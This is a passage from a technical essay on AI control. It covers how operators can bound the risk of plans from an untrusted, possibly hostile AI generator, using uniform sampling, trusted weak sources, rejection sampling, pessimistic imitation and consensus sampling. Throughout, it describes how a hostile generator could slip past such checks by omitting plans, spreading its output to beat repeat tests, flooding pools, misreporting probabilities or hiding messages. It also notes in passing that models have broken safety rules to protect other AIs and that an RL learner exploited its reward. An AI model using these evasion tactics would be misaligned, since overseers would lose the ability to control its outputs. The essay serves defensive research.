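In the same year, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani studied how to draw solutions uniformly. Counting makes this easy in principle. If a formula has 100 solutions and the first variable is true in 30 of them, a sampler sets it to true with probability 30%, then counts the remaining solutions to set the second variable, and so on. But exact counting is usually very hard.

Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank later used hashing to draw solutions uniformly with the help of an *NP oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly tells whether a formula has a solution. A capable untrusted AI could serve as the oracle if it proved its answers. But in practice the original algorithm can't handle more than a few tens of variables. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (2013) explains that it may have to list up to 2n² solutions for a formula with n variables, which is two million when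 n is 1,000.

### How large a problem samplers can handle

*Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014) introduced UniGen, a sampler that gives up exact uniformity for speed. UniGen estimates the number of solutions, adds enough random constraints to leave a small group, lists that group and draws from it. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that each solution's probability is within a factor of about 1 + ε of uniform, for a user-chosen ε of at least 1.71. UniGen sometimes returns nothing, but it succeeds at least 62% of the time.

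If an operator could use UniGen on the running example, the smallest permitted ε would limit M to about 2.7 and the chance of T to about 0.3%. Chakraborty and colleagues used ε = 6 in their experiments, which guarantees only that M is at most about 7, but their samples were much closer to uniform than that guarantee requires. They drew four million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions and could hardly distinguish the results from those of a perfectly uniform sampler.

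The largest formula in their tests had 486,193 variables, and each draw took about 13 minutes. That size is somewhat misleading, because 31 of the variables determined all the others. Chakraborty and colleagues call such a set an *independent support*, and UniGen applies its random constraints only to these variables. The independent support serves the same purpose as a canonical form, because its values fix the rest of the solution. In the 12 main benchmarks it had between 25 and 72 variables, which is a better measure of how much was left to choose. Researchers are still trying to sample at larger scales. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026), for example, uses graphics processors.

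UniGen's guarantee relies on the solver that lists each group, and a hostile solver could leave solutions out. Tan and colleagues removed the need for this trust in a closely related task, estimating how many solutions a formula has. A trusted source gives the same random bits to an untrusted counting program and a verified checker, so both construct the same random constraints. The program lists the solutions that satisfy these constraints. The checker tests each one and adds conditions that exclude the listed solutions. Another untrusted program must then prove that the resulting formula has no solution, and a second verified checker checks the proof.

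The test covered 1,896 benchmark problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory for each program. The untrusted program produced estimates with certificates for 1,202 problems, nine fewer than the ordinary version solved. The checkers fully confirmed 1,018 of these certificates and ran out of memory or time on the rest. When they succeeded, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average. The settings guaranteed an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time.

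A verified sampler would need little more than a random draw from one of these certified lists. The operator could also use the count to decide how many hash bits to use and to judge whether a report of failure was plausible. Tan and colleagues found several errors in the existing software, including a slight bias in its random bits. Such a bias matters because every bound on T depends on the operator's coin tosses being fair.

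### Testing a finished pool

An operator could test whether a pool looks random instead of relying on proofs. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) applied five statistical tests to seven samplers. Only UniGen3, a later version of UniGen, passed them all. SPUR, which has a theoretical guarantee of uniformity, failed four. Such guarantees apply to an algorithm, and the program that implements it may have bugs.

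The results also show that relying on one test is risky. A sampler called STS passed the most direct test, which compares how often each solution appears with how often it should, but failed the other four. The direct test needs about five samples for every possible solution, or more than five million for the running example. The other tests need fewer samples because they check only summary figures, such as how often each variable is true. Zeyen and colleagues note that a sampler designed to get such a figure right would pass the test for it.

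The *birthday test* counts repeats. In n uniform draws from N options, the expected number of matching pairs is n(n − 1)/2N. For a pool of 100 drawn from a million admissible plans, this is about 0.005. If a hostile generator drew the pool at random from the 1,024 plans in T, the expected number would be about 4.8, and the operator would almost certainly notice. But the generator can avoid repeats by choosing 100 different plans from T.

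A larger pool makes this restriction harder to hide. In a pool of 1,450, an honest source produces about one repeat, whereas a generator confined to T runs out of new plans after 1,024 and must repeat plans hundreds of times. The generator could avoid these repeats by mixing in plans from outside T. If T had 2,000 plans, the generator could fill the whole pool from T and include one deliberate repeat to match an honest source.

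Tests for particular features work better when the operator knows what to look for. In the earlier example of omission, an operator who thought to count password changes would notice that a pool of 100 plans had none. An operator who didn't think of this would have to test a huge number of features, and some would look suspicious by chance.

### Interactive proofs about distributions

Computer scientists have also asked whether a powerful but untrusted prover can help a verifier check a claim about a distribution. In the model Chiesa and Gur introduced in 2018, the prover knows the whole distribution, while the verifier can only draw samples from it and question the prover. A good protocol convinces the verifier when the claim is true and usually exposes a prover who lies.

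A prover gives only limited help in verifying that a distribution is uniform. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the verifier still needs a number of samples at least proportional to the square root of the number of options. The verifier already knows what a uniform distribution looks like, so it can work out an honest prover's answers alone. Any protocol that used fewer samples would therefore give a way to test uniformity without a prover, and such tests are known to need that many. Adding more provers doesn't help. Ignoring constant factors, the verifier needs about 1,000 samples for 2^20 options and about 10^15 for 2^100.

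Canonne and colleagues found that a prover can convince a verifier of the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, using a constant number of samples, however many options there are. Their motivating example is a company that wants to show a customer that its data contain interesting patterns. A hostile generator has no reason to prove that its own pool is skewed, but another party that knew how the generator behaved might be able to prove it.

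Many known protocols check *label-invariant* properties, which depend on how evenly the probability is spread and not on which options get it. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) reports that the best known protocols for checking these properties over N options use roughly N^(1/2) samples if the verifier can keep its random choices secret, and N^(2/3) if it can't. The verifier learns little about the generator's aims from evenness, since a distribution concentrated on 1,024 harmless plans is exactly as uneven as one concentrated on T. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), Herman and Rothblum have since extended such proofs to properties that depend on which options are likely.

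A more basic obstacle is that the verifier in these protocols draws independent samples from a fixed distribution. An operator would get the samples from the generator, which could sample uniformly during the test and then differently when a decision mattered. Random constraints with a proved list avoid this problem because the operator supplies the randomness.

### Where enumeration breaks down

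To prove that a list of grid plans is complete, the generator has to show that the verifier would reject every other plan with the right hash. The samplers can do this for Boolean formulas with a few dozen free choices. A one-day plan that decides every hour whether each of 20 power stations is on or off has 480 such choices, before adding uncertainty about weather and demand. Zeyen and colleagues note that UniGen3's random constraints grow quadratically with the number of variables, and they had to leave out formulas on which it took too long.

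The definition of "admissible" causes another difficulty. If a plan is admissible whenever somebody could prove it safe, a complete list requires showing that no plan left off it has a safety proof, which may be impossible. The operator could instead count only plans with a safety proof below a certain length. One plan may have many such proofs, which would act as padding, so the operator would have to hash the plan without its proof. Tan and colleagues' method allows this because it can count solutions by a chosen set of variables and ignore the rest.

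Operators can make enumeration feasible by deciding most of a plan themselves and leaving the generator perhaps 40 yes-or-no decisions. This suits routine scheduling better than research or engineering, where the operator wants an AI because nobody knows which decisions matter.

Even with a perfectly uniform draw, harmful plans may be more common than in the running example. Suppose the plan format allows an optional software module with 20 bits of settings that the specification doesn't restrict. For every plan without the module there are about a million with it, so a uniform draw will almost always pick a plan that installs it with random settings, which sensible engineers might never do. To favour the plans they would write, the operator needs a reference distribution based on more than which strings pass the verifier.

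## Drawing options from a weaker, trusted source

Operators can avoid the strange plans that a uniform draw can return by having a trusted source write the plans. This source could be a classical search program whose code people can read, a model that imitates human experts, or a language model too weak to pursue a hidden aim. The capable, untrusted AI then only scores the plans or gives advice.

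An untrusted AI can do the scoring because the quantilizer bound holds for any score, even a dishonest one. In the running example, if the operator draws from the tenth of the plans that the AI scores highest, the chance of T is at most about 1%. It can reach 9% if the operator instead takes the plan that the AI scores highest out of 100.

### What the draws cost

A weak source may need many attempts to produce one acceptable plan. If each draw is acceptable with probability p, then n independent draws include at least one acceptable plan with probability

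1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable option, the operator needs about 3/p draws, where p is the probability that a single draw is acceptable. If one draw in 10,000 is acceptable, that means about 30,000 draws. A small language model can write that many short programs, and an automatic verifier can check them, but a team of engineers can't write 30,000 plans for a power grid.

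As in the flooding example, when a verifier rejects nearly everything, the harmful plans it misses make up a larger share of the plans it accepts. If one in 10,000 of the trusted source's draws passes, and one in 100,000 is harmful and passes, then one in ten accepted plans is harmful.

### How far repeated sampling carries small models

The best-known measurements come from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They mainly compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was right. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, they report these scores on two sets of mathematics problems:

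| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, 1 sample | Omni-MATH test, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With 256 attempts, the base model did about as well as the trained versions or better. It solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems at least once, while a reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The results for programming were similar. Because reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets past the checks, an operator may trust a base model more, and can make up much of the difference in ability by drawing more samples.

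Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics questions, and it gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for programs, because each has to pass many tests.

More samples don't help equally with every problem. The base model left nearly a third of the Omni-MATH problems unsolved after 256 attempts, though it would have solved practically all of them if it had a 10.2% chance on each. The gains also vary between models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 0% of the AIME 2025 problems with one sample and 53% with 256, while Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 12%.

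Some critics of Yue and colleagues replied that reinforcement learning improves the reasoning as well as the final answers, and that counting correct answers misses this. The 2025 ProRL paper, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, argued that longer training on more varied tasks does let a model solve problems that its base model can't.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested both sides' models. Many published comparisons had limited the length of each answer, which put base models at a disadvantage because they tend to write more. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), one base model hit the limit on 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for a reinforcement-trained version. Yang found that most of the reported reversals, where the base model overtakes the trained one, were too small to distinguish from chance. Of nine public models tested at the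 shorter limits, only one passed a test for a real reversal. It passed narrowly, and no longer passed after a correction for testing several models.

On 1,060 new competition problems with a much longer limit, ProRL solved 72% with one attempt and its base model solved 60%. With 128 attempts, ProRL solved 2.1 percentage points fewer than its base model, a statistically significant difference, so its longer training didn't prevent a reversal. Two larger models showed no such loss, so reversals don't always happen.

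Yang traced ProRL's loss to 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and ProRL never did. ProRL usually finished its answers to these problems, and more than half of them gave the same wrong result. On other problems that the base model rarely solved, ProRL often improved several-fold. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Correct answers to these may never come up during training, so the model gets no reward for them. Keeping the trained model close to its base on such problems preserved the rare successes.

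Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that such a loss is sometimes unavoidable. In Liu's model, training moves probability between strategies that the AI uses on many problems, so making one strategy more likely makes another less likely. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, success falls on the problems that need the strategy that became less likely. The result does not hold if one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, because the AI can then switch to it without doing worse on any of them.

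In Yang's largest experiment, versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated up to 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 problems. With one attempt per problem, a version trained with reinforcement learning was 23 percentage points ahead of the base model. All four such versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, although only one of the four reversals was statistically significant. A version trained on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended up solving 24 more problems. If people wrote the reference solutions, training on them could strengthen a source without making it less trustworthy.

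Yue and colleagues found a larger gain from *distillation*, which trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. But if the stronger model is untrusted, distillation may pass on unwanted traits as well as skill, as the experiments on subliminal learning suggest.

An operator can't easily tell in advance how many draws a new problem needs. Yang points out that 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of either one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% in the first case and 4% in the second. Mathematics benchmarks come with known answers, but new tasks don't, so repeated sampling works only if the verifier can recognize a good plan. The weak specifications in many programming benchmarks show that it often can't.

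### Correcting an untrusted generator's choices

*Rejection sampling* is a standard statistical method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. It allows a capable generator to do the searching while the trusted source still determines how likely each plan is. Let P be the trusted source's distribution over admissible plans and G the untrusted generator's distribution. The operator finds a number K such that P(a) ≤ K × G(a) for every plan a, draws a plan from G, and keeps it with probability

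P(a) / (K × G(a)).

The chance that a draw produces plan a and the operator keeps it is therefore G(a) × P(a)/(K × G(a)) = P(a)/K. The kept plans follow P exactly, and the operator keeps one draw in K on average. K is a density ratio in the opposite direction from M, because it measures how much more likely a plan can be under P than under G.

Suppose P is uniform over the 2^20 admissible plans, and the generator takes half of its proposals from T and half from the rest. K is then about 2. The operator keeps nearly every proposal from outside T but only one in 1,024 of those from T, which brings the chance of selecting a plan in T back to one in 1,024, as under P. If the generator takes 999 of every 1,000 proposals from T, the correction still works, but K rises to about 1,000.

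This can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. If only one draw in 10,000 from the trusted source is admissible, sampling directly takes 10,000 draws for each admissible plan, while a generator with a K of 50 takes 50.

The method fails if the generator never proposes some of the honest plans. In the earlier example of omission, one in 16 admissible plans includes a password change, and the generator gives these plans zero probability. No value of K is large enough to fix this, and rejecting other plans can't add the missing ones.

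The operator can detect the gap from the acceptance rate. With K set to 2, the operator should keep 50% of the draws, but would keep only 46.9% if the plans with password changes were missing. A few thousand draws would be enough to notice the difference. However, the operator must know what share of the trusted source's plans are admissible to calculate the expected rate. If that share is about one in 10,000, a million trusted draws would measure it only to within about 10%, too rough to detect a 6% shortfall.

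The operator also needs to know G(a). A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, so someone running the model can multiply these to get the probability of a whole text. This becomes much harder if the model reasons before it answers, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same plan. The probabilities that a model states in its answer, as in Verbalized Sampling, cannot replace the calculated ones.

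### Short hints from a capable AI

The trusted source could instead write the plans after receiving a short hint from the capable AI. A hint of b bits can take 2^b values. Let D_h be the trusted generator's distribution after hint h, and suppose that these distributions average to its ordinary distribution D:

D(a) = (1/2^b) × sum over all hints h of D_h(a).

No term in the sum is negative, so D_h(a) ≤ 2^b × D(a) for every hint and every plan. The density ratio M is therefore at most 2^b, however the AI chooses the hint. If one in 1,024 plans from the trusted generator is in T, an eight-bit hint can raise the chance of drawing a plan in T to at most 256/1,024, or one in four.

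A good hint can help as much as a bad one can harm. If one draw in 10,000 is normally acceptable, eight bits of good advice could raise this to 2.6%, and about 116 draws would then give the same chance of finding an acceptable option as 30,000 draws without the advice.

The number of draws needs a limit, however. Suppose again that one admissible plan in 1,024 is in T, so about one draw in 10 million is both admissible and in T. An eight-bit hint can raise that probability to at most one in 40,000, so the chance of finding such a plan in 116 draws is at most 0.3%. But a hostile hint can also stop the trusted generator from producing any other admissible plan. An operator who kept drawing until a plan passed would then be certain to get one from T. With a limit of 116 draws, the operator would almost always abstain instead.

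The averaging condition holds exactly if the hint replaces eight of the coin tosses the trusted generator would otherwise have made at random, but it may fail badly if the hint is an instruction. For example, if hint 7 meant "install remote access", the trusted generator might write plans it would never have written unprompted. The bound still holds relative to the average over all 256 hints, which the operator can examine by sending random hints and checking the resulting plans.

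### What makes a source trustworthy

A classical search program has no hidden aim, and people can inspect its code. But if it searches for the highest score, it can exploit an incomplete specification as thoroughly as the simulated creatures that evolved to fall over did. It also needs a format in which it can list the possible plans, so it suits scheduling better than research.

The hope is that a small language model that rarely solves the task can't also hide a second purpose in its solution. This is plausible for a typical output, but the solutions selected from 30,000 draws are the model's rare best work, and its usual behaviour may be poor evidence about them.

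Imitating people seems safer because developers have a good idea of what people do, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitators will inherit undesirable human traits and may amplify them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

The 2025 paper instead proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains without having goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

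Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design first changes the data, so that the system learns from a record that a particular author made a claim, rather than learning to continue the text that makes it. The system separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. Someone can then ask whether a plan would cause a blackout, as well as what an engineer would say about it.

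Developers may train the system to predict the consequences of its answers, but the design also forbids them from rewarding it for bringing about any outcome or choosing between versions by what happens after release. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. At deployment, a guardrail uses the system's predictions to withhold any answer that would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm by too much.

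Their safety theorem has the same form as the density-ratio bound, with possible predictors in place of plans. It groups predictors by how well they fit the training data, and calls one dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

(largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training) × (largest factor by which training raises that share within a group).

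If the share is at most one in a billion and training raises it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million.

The theorem takes a few lines to prove, so the argument depends on the two factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, each hiding part of the danger from the guardrail. They think the second is small because nothing in training rewards those mistakes. This is plausible, but they assume a limit on the second factor rather than measuring it.

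Bengio and colleagues argue that even if training produced a system with aims that nobody rewarded, the system would still need the same rare pattern of coordinated mistakes. They accept that some of its internal knowledge might never appear in the explanations that people can check. Their argument does not cover harm from a single accidental mistake, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. They set out requirements for relabelling the data but do not give a finished method.

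Such a predictor would be most useful as a trusted scorer of plans or an extra check on them. It could also supply plans by predicting what a competent engineer would write, but this is imitation again, and the predictor might assign some probability to the author being malign. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers could use the same mathematics to turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin, the interviewer, reported that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice or ready in time to matter.

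### Steering an imitator

An imitator of trustworthy people may still give some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system that optimizes a score can exploit this.

They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of a person's past behaviour, favouring those with shorter descriptions. Any explanation of how an engineer acts has a variant that is identical until some event that has never happened, such as the first day the grid runs entirely on solar power, and then pursues a high score by any means. Both fit the engineer's past behaviour equally well. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it at least 2^−20 times the weight of the original. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about one in a million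 to behaviour the engineer would never consider.

A reinforcement learner can make that behaviour certain while its KL divergence from the imitator stays at about 20 bits. After the switch, the learner follows one of the imitator's own hypotheses, so the divergence stops growing, however long it continues. The cost bound multiplies the expected harm when D is the imitator, which is not zero, though it may be zero when D is the real engineer.

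More training data increases the allowance for safe optimization very slowly. The allowance depends on the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. A reinforcement learner based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) over the whole conversation. The learner learned that if the teacher said nothing, the student often said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. It settled into silence under the 20-nat limit and did so less consistently under the 10-nat limit. Another language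 model, judging pairs of conversations, preferred the original teacher to the trained one 85% of the time under the 10-nat limit and 89% under the 20-nat limit.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to making an event about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the learner had moved further from real human behaviour than from the model's version of it.

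A weak imitator plus a strict verifier could apply almost this much selection, since keeping one draw in 10,000 comes to 9.2 nats. The comparison is only rough, because the learner was optimizing a flawed reward, whereas a verifier that doesn't favour the bad behaviour wouldn't make it more common among the plans that pass. The silent teacher was also a poor result but hardly a dangerous one, and the theorem is about an idealized imitator that nobody can build. Still, together they are good reason not to assume that a model of safe people is as safe as the people it imitates.

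Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic imitator* as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give a plan probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities of all the actions may then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

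If the set includes the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A procedure that makes no plan more than M times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does therefore makes no plan more than M times as likely as the person would, so the cost bound applies to the person's own behaviour. The unprecedented event can no longer trigger the bad behaviour, because the true explanation gives that behaviour no probability and the imitator therefore gives it none either.

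The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains and asks for help, especially in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and others proved earlier that these requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total, but some may always be necessary. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the system can surpass it. Nobody yet has a practical way to build a faithful version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of different models might approximate the set of explanations, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities.

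## Combining several generators

An operator who finds trusted sources too weak may have access to several capable generators but no way to tell which are honest. Combining their proposals might let the honest generators limit what a hostile one can do. Most rules for combining proposals require some of the generators to be honest, but the operator doesn't have to know which ones. Whether some are honest depends on how independent the generators are.

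Suppose the operator has five generators for the running example. Four are honest and draw uniformly from the 2^20 admissible plans. The fifth proposes only plans from T.

### Pools, quotas and rankings

The simplest rule puts every admissible proposal into one pool and draws from it, so a hostile generator can flood the pool. If four honest generators each get five plans past the verifier and a hostile one gets 100, hostile plans make up 100 of the 120 candidates.

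The operator can prevent this by choosing a generator at random and then drawing one of its candidates. The hostile generator then wins one time in five, however many plans it submits, and the chance of a plan from T is

1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/1,024 ≈ 20.1%.

Taking five plans from each generator and then drawing uniformly from the merged plans gives the same result. But ranking the merged plans by score removes the cap, because the hostile generator's five plans could take the top five places.

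| Rule | Chance of a plan from T | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything, draw uniformly | 83% | Ignores differences in quality |
| Choose a generator, then draw one of its plans | 20.1% | Uses the strongest generator only a fifth of the time |
| Choose a generator, then take its best plan | at most 20.4% | The same, but gets the best of each list |
| Five plans from each, draw from the top five overall | up to 100% | Little, if the score is accurate |

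The cap also depends on what the operator does when a generator returns no plan. Suppose each honest generator finds an admissible plan half the time, while the hostile one always does. If the operator picks at random among the generators that returned a plan, the hostile generator's plan is chosen about 39% of the time. To keep that at 20%, the operator has to pick from all the generators and abstain when the one picked has no plan, which happens 40% of the time.

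If the operator has a 20% chance of choosing the hostile generator in each decision, the chance of choosing it at least once in ten decisions is 89%. Adding honest generators reduces this risk only slowly, since capping the chance at 1% per decision requires 99 honest generators for each hostile one.

Experiments with language models show that one bad agent can make a combined answer much less accurate when the outputs are merged without safeguards. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) tested a "mixture of agents", in which several models answer in layers and a final model combines their answers. In the worst case it found, one deceptive agent cut accuracy on a reading test to 44.3%, close to the score of a system that hadn't seen the passage. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to a multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell by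 8.6 to 10 percentage points under three existing ways of combining the agents, but by 2.9 points under a learned rule that chose which agents communicate.

A learned rule can reduce an agent's influence when the agent's answers turn out to be wrong. Plans from T pass every check, so the rule would have no detected errors to learn from.

### Waiting for two generators to agree

A stricter operator could accept a plan only if two generators both propose it. Two honest lists of 100, drawn from 2^20 plans, share on average

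100 × 100 / 2^20 ≈ 0.01 plans,

so the operator would abstain about 99% of the time. Lists of 1,024 plans would share one on average, but realistic tasks allow far more than a million plans.

Longer lists also weaken the protection, because each extra honest proposal gives the hostile generator another chance to agree. Suppose the hostile generator lists all 1,024 plans in T. It can then agree with an honest generator only on a plan from T. An honest list of 100 contains such a plan about 9% of the time, and a list of 1,024 does about 63% of the time.

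Exact agreement works better for short answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families on mathematics problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of these answers were right. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, they agreed on only a third of the problems, so requiring unanimity left the other two thirds unanswered. All of the agreed answers were right, compared with 70% of answers when the panel had to answer every problem.

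Many different solutions can lead to the same final answer, such as "42". An operator can similarly group equivalent plans. If a canonical form reduced the 2^20 plans to 1,000 groups, two lists of 100 would have about ten groups in common. A trusted program would then have to choose the plan within the group. Otherwise the hostile generator could agree with the other generator on a harmless-looking group but supply the version that serves its own aim.

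### Consensus sampling

Generators can also agree on an option that only one of them proposed, if each was about as likely to produce it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) builds an algorithm on this idea. If one model produces an output that a second model was equally likely to produce, using it is no riskier than sampling from the second model, even if the first is hostile.

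The algorithm takes k models, a number s of them that the operator assumes are safe, and a limit R on the number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and sample an option from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this option.
3. Return the option with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all k.

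If R rounds pass without returning an option, the algorithm abstains.

If s = 2 and three models give an option probabilities of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, the algorithm accepts it 90% of the time, because the two lowest probabilities average 0.9% and all three average 1.0%. If they give another option 30%, 0.01% and 0.01%, the algorithm accepts it about one time in 1,000, because two of the models would almost never propose it.

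The guarantee follows from the acceptance step. A round proposes an option with a probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average, so the round returns the option with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the safest s. Adding up over all harmful options and over R rounds gives

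chance of a harmful option ≤ R × average chance among the safest s models.

Like the quantilizer's bound, this bound holds for any definition of harm. It also holds however the other k − s models behave. If the reference distribution is the average of the s safe models, the density ratio M is at most R.

In the five-generator example, with s = 4, each round returns a plan from T with probability 1/1,024 and a plan outside T about three quarters of the time. The chance of ending up with a plan from T is therefore about 0.13%, compared with 20.1% when the operator chooses a generator first. This example favors consensus sampling because the four honest generators have identical distributions.

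As with rejection sampling, the operator has to calculate the probabilities from the models. If a hostile company reported its model's probabilities instead, it could claim that the model was as unlikely as the honest ones to propose a plan from T, and the algorithm would then accept the plan nearly every time.

### Why the number of rounds needs a limit

With two models and s = 1, the probability that the algorithm returns a given option in a round is the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it. Suppose the honest model is uniform over the 2^20 admissible plans, and the hostile one puts all its probability on T. A round can't return a plan outside T, because the hostile model gives such plans zero probability. It returns a plan from T with probability at most 1/1,024, because the honest model gives T at most that much. Over R rounds, the chance of returning a plan from T is at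 most R/1,024.

With ten rounds, the algorithm returns a plan from T less than 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. With 1,000 rounds, it can return one 62% of the time. If the operator allows unlimited rounds and the hostile model spreads its probability over T, the algorithm is certain to return a plan from T eventually. An operator who reruns the algorithm whenever it abstains in effect allows unlimited rounds, because two runs of ten rounds are equivalent to one run of 20.

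More generally, let Z be the chance that a single round returns anything. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R after R rounds, and removing the limit on rounds raises the risk to at most 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s models. With the five generators, Z is about three quarters, so removing the limit would do little harm. With the two models, Z can be 1/1,024 or lower, which makes the bound useless.

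Kalai and colleagues show that a hostile model has no more influence than it would if the algorithm drew R options from the safe models and let the hostile model choose one or none. Its influence is therefore at most log2(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits with ten rounds. The limit applies to each request separately. An operator who used the two-model version for 100 daily plans, with ten rounds each, could expect up to about one plan from T.

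No other rule can improve on this trade-off between risk and abstention. A different rule that abstained no more often would have to give some option a higher probability than consensus sampling does. This would weaken its worst-case guarantee, because the safe models might be exactly the s models that assign that option the lowest probabilities.

### When honest models rarely overlap

The main drawback of consensus sampling is that it can abstain. How often it does so depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. For two models, this is the sum, over all options, of the smaller of the probabilities the two models assign. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35% for ten rounds, and getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which weakens the safety guarantee to a factor of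 44.

The overlap may be far smaller for long texts. Suppose two honest models write the same plan, but at each of 20 points, each model chooses between a wording they share and one that the other never uses. They can both write only the text that uses the shared wording throughout. If the choices are even and independent, each model writes that text with probability 2^−20, so the overlap is about one in a million and the algorithm would almost always abstain.

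Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation and cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained the same way. They also point out that a good model tends to continue in the style it started with, so small differences may not multiply this quickly.

To increase overlap, they suggest having large models give short hints to a small trusted model, or only check its outputs, so that most of the text comes from one shared distribution. The method also suits narrow questions better than essays, since models can easily overlap on a yes-or-no answer. An operator could instead multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1, which reduces abstention but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

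A safe majority also matters for usefulness. With s = 1, the risk bound still holds, but a hostile model can force abstention by giving every useful option zero probability.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. For each of 30 prompts, two sources sampled normally from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in an image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and the hostile source gave its own image a probability of one. With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

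*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the algorithm abstains too often, and proposes a version that never does. This version records rejected options and, if every round fails, returns one of those that came closest to acceptance. Its risk bound has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that this last choice is harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible, which is reasonable if Z is large. But if Z is one in a million, all ten rounds of a ten-round run will almost always fail, and the operator will get an option whose risk the bound does not limit.

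### Agreement one token at a time

Models that disagree about a whole text may still agree about most of its parts. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) combines models at each token. The researchers train a separate copy of one base model on each source of data and use the copies' joint predictions to write new training answers. They then train a fresh copy on these answers, so the final system runs only one model.

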